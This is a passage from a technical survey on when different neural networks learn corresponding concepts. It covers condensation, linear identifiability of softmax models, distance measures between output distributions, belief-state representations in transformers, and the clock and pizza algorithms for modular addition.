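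Counting observables can also be misleading. A hundred pixels from one corner of a region give less information about its outline than a hundred scattered pixels do. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a relation that defines when one set of observables "almost contains" another, for instance when every point of the second set is within a certain distance of the first. Somebody has to choose that relation, and he would like the choice to be approximately unique as well, but he has no theorem showing that it is.

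Two valid sets of latents for a random walk may not match one to one. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each equally likely to be forwards or backwards, and the observables are the positions after every step. Alice takes the position at step 500 as her widest latent. Given that position, the first half of the walk is independent of the second. She then cuts each half in the middle, and continues until she has a tree of intervals with one position as the latent for each. Bob does the same but cuts at different steps. Both trees have exactly the right independence, although they may share no cut points.

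Knowing only the starting point leaves about 5.5 bits of uncertainty about the walker's position at step 500. If Bob has cuts at steps 492 and 508, knowing the walker's positions at those steps reduces the uncertainty to about 2 bits, and closer cuts reduce it further. So a few of Bob's latents, which may come from several levels of his tree, approximately determine one of Alice's. Eisenstat asks whether a similar relation holds between the coarse-grained variables that physicists use for a magnet near its critical temperature, where patches of aligned atoms exist at every scale. If it does, two physicists who average over the atoms differently would have concepts that are translatable but not identical.

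### Condensing strings

Condensation has an algorithmic version, in which strings replace random variables and lengths replace entropies. It would apply to a single dataset without requiring Alice and Bob to agree on a probability distribution. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form, in which a main program has access to a list of other strings, and together they must output every observation along with its location. To score a question, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still gets the requested observations right, then adds up the lengths of what remains. The rules also count the information needed to track the strings' lengths, because otherwise the arrangement of the list could encode data that the score doesn't include.

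Ideally, a picture of two red squares on a black background would be encoded as a main program and separate strings for the general idea of a red square, each particular square, and the background. Answering a question about one red pixel then requires reading the main program, the general string and the string for the square containing that pixel, which is a lot to read for one colour. Answering a question about all the pixels in that square requires the same three strings, and for that question the amount read is close to the minimum.

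This form fails for observables that contain less than one bit. Take a long random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Each bit has 0.88 bits of entropy, and we would like one latent for the 70% and a separate latent for each bit. But a separate string for each bit can't be shorter than one bit, so knowing the percentage doesn't shorten it. An algorithm that minimised the score would either drop the percentage or lump bits together, and lumping them means that answering a question about one bit requires reading the code for several. *Condensation and Relevance* points out that the problem persists even for a coin that lands heads 99.999% of the time.

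Demski suggests fixing this by letting symbols count as different numbers of bits. A symbol with probability $p$ counts as $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a likely symbol can count as much less than one bit. With three equally likely kinds of weather, each day would have its own symbol, counted as 1.58 bits, whereas an efficient binary code has to mix several days together. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* attributes a similar unpublished idea to Eisenstat, in which the widest latent supplies a probability distribution for all the others. This solves the problem in principle but makes examples harder to work out by hand.

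Agreement theorems for strings are less developed than those for random variables. The natural approach is to restate almost perfect condensation using Kolmogorov complexity instead of entropy. Researchers have worked through the argument for two particular arrangements of latents, with an error that grows each time they apply the merging step. Eisenstat expects well-separated latents to match one-to-one in general, as in the probabilistic version, but this may require a further assumption, for example that neither model contains an unnecessary latent.

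### Choosing the questions and finding the latents

All these theorems assume that Alice and Bob start with the same observables. Eisenstat calls them "given variables", because dividing experience into variables already imposes some concepts on it. Demski prefers to think of them as questions that someone wants to answer. On this view Alice and Bob need to agree only on the questions, not the answers, and two very different minds could plausibly start from the readings of scientific instruments.

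The choice of observables still affects which concepts emerge. If the whole three-word sentence were one observable, there would be only one possible scope, and storing the raw sentence would be a perfect condensation with no separate topic. Kirchner notes that using grammatical phrases as observables instead of word positions gives a different theory of what the concepts are about. The earlier objection that natural latents depend on how one divides up the world therefore applies to condensation too, but condensation makes the consequences easier to examine, because a finer division keeps more of the possible scopes separate.

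In the three-word example, keeping a separate notebook for every question means reading 4 bits for two words when 3 would do. This counters an objection from a commenter on Demski's review, who says that separate notebooks are always "perfect". But the counterargument depends on the rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label, which Demski finds artificial. If the clerk could choose which notebooks to fetch, the way to read least would be to prepare a compressed answer for each possible request and fetch only that. Shared concepts would then save storage but not reading, so Demski suggests a theory that trades off the two, though its theorems might not be as clean.

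Eisenstat's theory includes no algorithm for finding a good condensation. Three observables have seven possible scopes, and each additional observable roughly doubles the number, so 50 words have about $10^{15}$. Kirchner suggests considering only scopes that correspond to phrases and clauses, which would make the search far smaller but would also build a linguist's concepts into the result. Condensation also ignores how much computation it takes to work out an answer from the latents after reading them. A learner with limited time might prefer to read more if this made the answer easier to work out.

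Nobody knows how often real data have condensations good enough for the theorems to be informative. The successful examples, such as clusters and repeated rolls of dice, have many observables that depend on the same few causes. Photographs have that feature too, but Eisenstat doubts that the colours at different points of a scene will satisfy even the version of almost perfect condensation with a geometric relation. Kirchner has scored features from small language models by how well they condense text, but has not tested whether two good condensations of the same text agree.

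## When a network's outputs fix its representation

Natural latents and condensation apply to models of any form, but many networks in use have a form that leads to a more concrete kind of correspondence. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, a matrix converts one network's final representation into the other's. This is an example of identifiability, the property that a model's output distribution fixes its internal representation up to a stated class of transformations.

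The networks in question end in a step called softmax:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's last representation of the input $x$, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector of the same length for each possible output $y$. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that this family includes many image classifiers and the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predict tokens (words or pieces of words). The outputs can't fix a network's individual weights, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. But the paper proves that the outputs do fix $f$, up to an invertible linear map.

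### From equal outputs to a matrix

Suppose Alice's network uses $f$ and $g$, Bob's uses $f'$ and $g'$, and their probabilities always agree. Pick one output $y_0$ as a reference. In the ratio of two probabilities the denominators cancel, so

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot[g(y)-g(y_0)] = f'(x)\cdot[g'(y)-g'(y_0)]$$

The vectors in brackets do not depend on $x$. Each choice of $y$ therefore gives one linear equation between $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ that holds for every input. Now choose $M$ outputs besides $y_0$, and put Alice's $M$ difference vectors in the columns of a matrix $L$ and Bob's in $L'$. The equations become $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

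$$f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)$$

The diversity condition requires that some choice of outputs makes these matrices invertible, which takes at least $M+1$ possible outputs. GPT-2 has far more than that, with about 50,000 tokens and a representation of roughly a thousand numbers.

For example, let $M = 2$ and let the outputs be "cat", "dog" and "truck". Alice's vectors for them are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so her two numbers are the log-odds of a dog and of a truck, each relative to a cat. Bob's vectors are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. For a blurry photograph, both networks give probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Alice's representation must be $(\ln 2, \ln 4) \approx (0.69, 1.39)$. Bob's two numbers must add up to 0.69 and differ by 1.39, so his is about $(1.04, -0.35)$. The same conversion works for every photograph:

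$$f'(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} f(x)$$

An experimenter can estimate this matrix by ordinary regression, whereas the function translating between two natural latents may be impossible to compute in practice. The matrix also preserves any property that depends only on linear structure. In many language models, for instance, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues proved in *All or None* (2024) that, under suitable conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none.

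However, the outputs do not fix which photographs are neighbours, because Bob's network could stretch one of its axes and shrink the matching entries of $g'$ to compensate. Individual axes need not match between the two networks either. In the example, Alice's first number is the sum of Bob's two numbers.

### When the outputs are not diverse enough

If we remove "truck" from the example, only two outputs remain, which give one equation for two numbers. Suppose the difference between the vectors for "dog" and "cat" is $(1,0)$ in both networks. The first number must then be the log-odds of a dog in both. The second number has no effect on the output, so it could encode the photograph's brightness in Alice's network and the time of day in Bob's, in which case no matrix converts one network's representation into the other's.

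Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to such cases. They project each representation onto the part that affects the output and prove that an invertible linear map relates these parts, even when the two representations have different lengths. In the example with cats and dogs, the shared part is a single number, and the theorem does not constrain the rest.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

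Two separately trained networks almost never have identical outputs, so the theorem matters in practice only if a version of it holds when outputs differ slightly. KL divergence is the natural measure of this difference, since standard training minimises it, up to a constant. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two networks' outputs can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations.

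We can see why with four labels. Alice's network places the vectors for "cat", "dog", "truck" and "ship", in that order, a quarter turn apart on a circle of radius 10. It represents each photograph by a vector of length 1 pointing toward the correct label. Bob's network does the same but with "dog" and "truck" swapped. Given a photograph of a cat, both networks assign "cat" a probability above 99.99%. They differ only in which label is least likely, with Alice's giving "truck" and Bob's giving "dog" a probability of about two in a billion. The KL divergence between their outputs is about 0.0007 bits. Yet Alice's network represents cats and trucks by opposite vectors, while Bob's represents them by vectors at right angles. Any linear map would keep opposite vectors opposite, so the best linear map from Alice's representation to Bob's accounts for only half the variation in Bob's.

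In the general construction, Nielsen and colleagues permute the labels' vectors, move each cluster of inputs along with its label, and then lengthen the labels' vectors. In their numerical test, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when two representations are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

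The derivation of the matrix gives equal weight to the equations for probable and improbable labels. KL divergence gives improbable labels almost no weight, so it can be tiny while their equations are badly wrong. The same problem affects networks with nearly perfect training loss, because a dataset with one correct label per input provides little information about how a network should rank the wrong ones. The representations may still correspond in a weaker sense. In the four-label example, Alice's vector and Bob's vector determine each other, since each reveals the label.

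Nielsen and colleagues observed something similar when they trained image classifiers with two-number representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. "Truck" and "automobile" were always neighbours, but the trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one training run and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This is evidence that similar performance does not guarantee similar representations. It doesn't directly demonstrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Representing ten classes in two dimensions may also make such rearrangements more common than in a wider network.

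### Distances that do give a guarantee

To get a guarantee, one needs a distance that takes improbable outputs seriously. Nielsen and colleagues use differences in log-probability. For an output $y$, the main term in their distance is

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\psi(y)} - \frac{\log p'(y \mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-odds of $y$ relative to the reference output. The full distance is the largest of several terms like this one. If it is at most $\epsilon$, a measure of how far the representations are from a linear match, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. With 1,000 dimensions, the bound is informative only for $\epsilon$ below 0.0005. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart.

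Networks with closer output distributions seem to have more similar representations even where the bound doesn't apply. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 neurons to classify points in a plane, using 20 random starts for each width. Wider networks had closer output distributions by the new measure and more similar representations.

A simpler distance appeared the next year. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the logits, which are the values $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the softmax, shifted to average zero for each input:

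$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $u(x)$ is the vector of Alice's logits and $u'(x)$ is Bob's. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, though the guarantee weakens if the logits barely vary in some direction. The logit distance between the four-label networks is about 14, so it detects the swap that KL divergence missed.

KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every output has a probability of at least $\tau$ in both networks:

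$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{KL}$$

with the divergence measured using natural logarithms. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000. Even then, a divergence of 0.001 would allow a squared logit distance of about 23,000, so the bound is of little use for language models.

The choice of distance matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher", usually by minimising KL divergence. In experiments on synthetic data and images, Nielsen and colleagues found that matching logits instead gave students whose representations were closer to a linear transformation of the teacher's. On an image dataset with labelled attributes, those students also kept more of the attributes that a linear classifier could read from the teacher.

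### Earlier layers and other kinds of training

The softmax theorem covers only the last representation. The outputs constrain an earlier layer's representation only if the later layers do not distort it too much. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for two networks with equal outputs. If the later layers preserve distances, the distances between hidden vectors are the same in both networks, so the two representations can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. If those layers locally stretch or shrink distances by a factor of up to $1+L$, the mismatch remaining after such a transformation is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for one of 10%. The distortion is hard to measure, and it must be large in a classifier that maps very different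 photographs of cats to nearly the same output.

When two networks' representations differ only by a rotation, independent component analysis may resolve the difference by finding axes along which the data vary as independently as possible. Nelson and colleagues prove that this technique can reduce the ambiguity to the order and signs of the axes, so that each axis of one network matches an axis of the other. They call agreement between training runs statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability, or agreement with the variables that generated the data, requires further assumptions about the data.

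Some training objectives guarantee a good match even when training is slightly imperfect. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar representations to two related views of the same thing, while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) considers data generated by Gaussian hidden variables, each with a correlation of $\rho$ between the two views. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the square of a hidden variable has a correlation of only 0.81, so a network that represented the square would have a higher loss. Suppose the loss is within $\delta$ of its minimum and the error in keeping the coordinates uncorrelated is at most $\epsilon$. Then some rotation $Q$ of the true variables $z$ satisfies

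$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z)-Qz\rVert^2 \le D+(\epsilon+D)^2, \qquad D=\frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}$$

where $h(z)$ is the learned representation. With $\rho = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the error is at most about 0.06. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the result to some other distributions. There the bound depends on the gap between the correlation of the hidden variables themselves and the highest correlation of any nonlinear function of them. If the gap is small, the network can swap in a nonlinear function at little cost.

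### From representations to concepts

To relate a language model's representation to concepts, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate the text. The context $x$ and the next token $y$ are independent given the concepts $c$, which is the mediation condition from earlier. They show that the representation is then approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts:

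$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c \mid x)] + b$$

This requires diverse outputs, as before, and the context and next token together must nearly determine the concepts. Knowing the next token alone must barely change the concepts' probabilities, and once the context is known, swapping one next token for another must also have little effect on them. The concepts are therefore not natural latents over the context and the next token, since one token is far from enough to recover them. The approximation becomes accurate as the conditions approach their ideal form, but the theorem does not provide a measure of its accuracy for any particular language model.

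If such a formula holds, it could explain why a simple linear classifier can often read a concept such as the language of a text from a model's activations. But the formula doesn't show how to separate the concepts, because the vector $[\log p(c \mid x)]$ has an entry for every combination of concept values. Twenty yes-or-no concepts would need about a million entries, far more than the representation has. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) derive a version with separate entries for each concept, which needs only 40. This version assumes that the context alone nearly determines every concept. Even then, many different sets of concepts could produce the same representation. To choose among them, Liu and colleagues also assume that only a few concepts are active in any one context.

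Other researchers recover single concepts by comparing datasets. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) give the example of photographs of sharks, which involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and of turtles, which involve "shell" and "ocean". They prove that comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the other concepts. It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but separating those two from each other would take a class that has only one of them. If the classes are diverse enough, each concept that varies between them can be identified up to relabelling and a possibly nonlinear change of scale. The proof makes no assumption about the form of the concepts' distributions, but it requires that the hidden concepts generate the image through a smooth, invertible function. The learned model must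 also match the data in every class while using no more links between classes and concepts than the true model does.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of datasets required by recovering only the chosen concepts. It treats a concept as a direction in a hidden space, and each dataset as a noisy selection of examples with a particular value of some concept, such as dark red objects. Under mild assumptions, $n + 2$ datasets are enough to recover $n$ basic concepts. For three concepts in a 1,000-dimensional space, that means 5 datasets, while most earlier guarantees would need about 1,000.

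*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a structure that many of these proofs share. Let $a$ be a known condition, such as the class of an image, that changes the distribution of the hidden concepts $c$, and let $a_0$ be a reference condition. If two models agree about the data under every observed condition, some transformation of the concept space relates them, and it must preserve the log-ratios $\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0)$. In one of the paper's examples, these ratios are linear in $c$, so with enough different conditions the transformation must also be linear, apart from a shift, by essentially the same argument as for softmax networks. The two models agree about a new condition exactly when the transformation also preserves that condition's log-ratio, so matching concepts on the observed conditions doesn't by itself guarantee matching predictions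 under new ones.

### How the assumptions differ from those about natural latents

The theorem about natural latents applies to any kind of model and tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it is useful only where a natural latent exists. Linear identifiability can hold even without one. In the earlier noisy-bits example, Alice's and Bob's latents did not determine each other. If both instead use softmax networks with one-number representations to predict the second bit from the first, each representation must be a multiple of the log-odds, possibly shifted by a constant. Bob can no longer choose the second bit as his latent, because his network has to compute its representation from the first bit.

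This advantage comes from restricting the models. Both networks must have the softmax form and agree very closely even about outputs that almost never occur. The theorem also matches whole representations without singling out individual concepts. If a direction in Alice's representation tracks trees, the theorem guarantees a matching direction in Bob's, but it gives no reason to expect Alice's to have one. By contrast, a natural latent over two halves of a landscape would pick out specific information. Results that do single out concepts use additional ingredients, such as labelled classes, sparsity or independence.

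### Whether training selects matching solutions

Training might favour one internal arrangement of a network even when many would produce the same outputs. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) proved a result of this kind for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains the proof and how its conclusion can fail.

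Suppose the task is to output two independent numbers of equal variance, and the training labels contain random noise. Alice's network receives the numbers directly, while Bob's receives the second one multiplied by 3. Each network has two layers, with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The loss depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so $W_1$ can stretch the hidden layer in any direction as long as $W_2$ reverses the change. The solutions with the lowest loss therefore almost all differ from one another in the geometry of their hidden layers.

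Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps based on random samples of the data. To a first approximation, it minimises the loss plus a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is the step size. Stretching the hidden layer changes this penalty even though it doesn't change the loss. Let $H$ be the matrix that converts the two original numbers into the hidden layer. For Bob's network, with noise of equal size on both labels, the penalty is proportional to

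$$10\,\lVert H^{-1}\rVert^2 + 2\,\lVert H\rVert^2$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is smallest when $H$ stretches both numbers equally, by about 1.5. For Alice's network the 10 becomes a 2, and the best $H$ leaves both numbers at their original size. The two hidden layers then match up to a rotation and an overall scale.

The general theorem allows the two networks to have different widths, depths and input transformations, with fixed invertible matrices before and after the trained layers. At the minimum of the penalised loss, as the step size approaches zero, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale. This match is stronger than linear identifiability because rotation and uniform scaling preserve which inputs are neighbours. A rotation can still mix the axes, so individual neurons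 need not match.

Ziyin and Chuang describe several ways to break the match:

| Departure from the theorem | Why the match fails |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | Training balances the sizes of the weights in different layers, which makes hidden layers depend on how the input is scaled |
| Infinitesimally small training steps | Certain differences between neighbouring layers never change, so the result depends on the starting weights |
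| Different transformations of the labels | The hidden layers adapt to the labels as well as the inputs |
| Stopping at a saddle point | The network has learned only part of the target function |
| Features that appear in only one dataset | The networks have different information to represent |
| A matching solution where the loss curves too sharply | SGD becomes unstable before reaching it |
| Prediction errors that depend on the input | The proof needs the remaining errors to be independent of the input |

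Weight decay is the most important of these in practice because it is so common. In the example, a small amount of weight decay without the gradient penalty makes Bob's hidden layer stretch the second number by $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ relative to the first, while Alice's scales both equally. Musat's theorem gave a reason to think that weight decay favours short programs, so it may make networks simpler while also preventing their hidden layers from matching exactly.

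The proof identifies the minimum of an approximate objective but does not show that SGD reaches it. Experiments provide some evidence that it does. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed images of handwritten digits, and every pair of layers became aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with a nonlinear activation function, which the theorem doesn't cover. Ziyin and Chuang predicted that transforming the labels would break the alignment, but this was untested when they published the prediction.

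## Experiments where the true structure is known

When researchers generate a network's training data themselves, they know which hidden variables produced it. They can then check whether the network has learned those variables, as well as whether it resembles other networks.

### Planted concepts and the condensation score

In 2026 Kirchner tested whether the condensation score, the number of bits someone reads to answer a question, could pick out concepts he had planted in artificial data. Each example was a row of eight vectors that depended on seven hidden yes-or-no flags. One flag affected the whole row, two each affected half of it, and four each affected one pair of neighbouring vectors. Every flag was on 15% of the time. The vectors had only six dimensions, so the seven flags overlapped and a method had to separate them.

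Kirchner compared candidate concepts from three sources: a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active directions (features) from a large set; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most; and random directions, as a control. He used a threshold to turn each direction into a yes-or-no concept, and defined its scope as the positions it was correlated with. On a scale where storing every vector separately scores 0% and the planted flags score 100%, the sparse autoencoder scored 86%. At its best threshold, its features were on 15% of the time, which is the true rate. PCA and the random directions did much worse.

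The same ranking held for activations from a small transformer and from GPT-2 on 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, though the gaps were smaller. The sparse autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a".

The ranking reversed on a third task, where PCA scored higher than the sparse autoencoder. Kirchner gave GPT-2 five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and GPT-2 correctly continued with the second word 75% of the time. Positions 1 and 6 share the identity of the first word, which takes 5.6 bits to specify because the word came from a pool of 50. Kirchner allowed each method four concepts. The sparse autoencoder's four each detected a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", so all of them were off for 92% of prompts and together they carried only about 0.6 bits. PCA's four were each on for about 20% of the words, and four such splits can carry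 up to 2.9 bits. With a pool of eight words, four single-word detectors would carry 2 of the 3 bits, and PCA's lead shrank when Kirchner reduced the pool to that size. The score therefore partly reflects whether a method's assumptions suit the form of the concept.

The results also depend on how one assigns scopes. In the earlier example of three words on one topic, deleting a transformer's topic feature worsens its predictions of words 2 and 3 but not of word 1, because the transformer predicts word 1 before it has any evidence about the topic. Defining scope by these effects would wrongly leave word 1 out of the topic's scope.

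Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations agree, but he suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether their best concepts match as the objectivity theorem predicts. His results support using the score to compare methods, but they are not evidence of correspondence between models.

### Networks that track hidden states

A hidden Markov process moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can keep a probability for each state and update these probabilities after every token. If $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the chance of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then the new belief is

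$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose a process endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position and sees a 1 should believe with probability 2/3 that it was the fixed 1, so that a random bit comes next, and with probability 1/3 that it was the random bit, so that a 0 comes next. If another 1 follows, the next token must be 0.

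The belief contains everything in the past that matters for the future, so it mediates between them. Any other summary of the past that predicts the whole future equally well must determine the belief, apart from distinctions between hidden states that never affect the tokens. The belief is usually not a natural latent, because the future tokens alone don't reveal it. The theory doesn't guarantee that the belief determines the other summary, or that the belief is easy to read from it.

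Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs for Mess3 form an intricate fractal. A linear map from the transformer's 64-number activations to the true beliefs reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

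A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer matched distances between the true beliefs well ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the transformer had kept information about later tokens, although its training rewarded only predictions of the next one. No single layer contained all of this information, so the experimenters had to combine every layer to recover it. Another researcher had already built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, which shows that the linear form comes from training and isn't required by the task.

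Other architectures give similar results. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which read tokens one at a time and update an internal state. Besides Mess3, they used Bloch Walk, a process that no machine with finitely many hidden states can generate. The mathematics of a single quantum bit describes this process compactly, and the possible beliefs about its state fill part of a disc. The networks' activations mapped linearly onto this disc, even though the networks run on ordinary computers. The activations fitted a conventional approximation with many more dimensions much less well. For transformers and LSTMs, one of the recurrent types, the angles between recovered beliefs matched the theoretical angles with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99.

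This is good evidence that different architectures can contain the same latent in linearly readable form. However, each network was compared with the theory, not with the other networks, and the angles were measured after a fitted map was applied to the activations. Two such networks could still contain different additional information and differ in which inputs they represent as neighbours.

The networks can also reach the same beliefs by different steps. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The final activations matched the true beliefs, but the activations halfway through the layer formed a different fractal. This happens because attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, processes them in parallel and adds up a separate correction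 from each one. The exact rule instead computes each belief from the previous one. In one version of Mess3, each correction should shrink by a factor of 0.55 for every step further into the past, and the trained attention weights closely matched this prediction. A recurrent network can update step by step, so there is no obvious reason for it to form the intermediate fractal.

### Separate places for separate causes

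Most useful models contain many latent variables, and a network could represent them jointly or separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) ran five independent hidden processes side by side and gave each of the 432 combinations of their outputs its own token, with nothing in the token to mark it as a combination. Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions, so a network that tracks the processes separately needs $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions. A network that represents all combinations of hidden states jointly needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$.

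After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Larger transformers gave similar results, even though they had ample room for the joint representation. Recurrent networks matched these results only partly, because the variation in the wider ones spread more smoothly over many dimensions.

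The experimenters then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are noise, the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, and tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. Training therefore favoured separate representations at first, even where they were not optimal.

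In these experiments, the models represented separate causes in separate places, although the theorem about natural latents does not guarantee this. The causes also varied independently, which is seldom true of concepts such as a tree and its branches.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers can compare networks more strictly on tasks with known correct answers, because they can work out the algorithm each network uses. A popular choice is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which $10 + 3 = 1$ on a 12-hour clock.

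Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks that they studied placed the numbers around circles, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. From there, two algorithms seemed possible. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles and compares the result with the angle of each candidate answer $c$. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. The scores that they give to $c$ are

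$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both scores are highest when $c$ is the correct sum, but the pizza score shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the pairs' sums are 8 and 0. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

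In a transformer with attention fixed to be uniform, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75%. A standard transformer showed the signs of the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed the two kinds of attention, networks switched abruptly from one apparent algorithm to the other, at a point that depended on the network's width. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and around a tenth of the deeper ones did.

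Later work disputes that clocks and pizzas are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Most first-layer neurons respond to the inputs as a wave of a single frequency, so each is active for a set of answers spaced around the circle, roughly like the set of numbers that share a remainder. The network combines several frequencies so that only the correct answer gets a high score.

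McCracken and colleagues prove that on the order of $\log n$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones modulo $n$. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew at about that rate. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks stayed accurate over a wide range of training settings.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined the trained networks released by Zhong and colleagues. For one frequency, the inputs to the first-layer neurons formed the same disc in the supposed clock as in the supposed pizza, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of their variation. The clock's neurons were also most active when $a$ was close to $b$, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza. But a simpler network that received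 the two numbers side by side, without first adding their vectors, formed a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. A linear map can convert the torus into the disc, but not the disc into the torus.

Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the networks' output scores and their sensitivity to the inputs, while the later papers concentrate on neurons, especially in the first layer. Two networks with the same disc early on could still process it differently afterwards, and McCracken and colleagues found that later layers of transformers contain wave patterns that simpler networks lack. Two networks could also share an abstract algorithm and the same kind of features, yet have few matching features. There are 29 distinct frequencies modulo 59, so if each network used five at random, they would share fewer than one on average.

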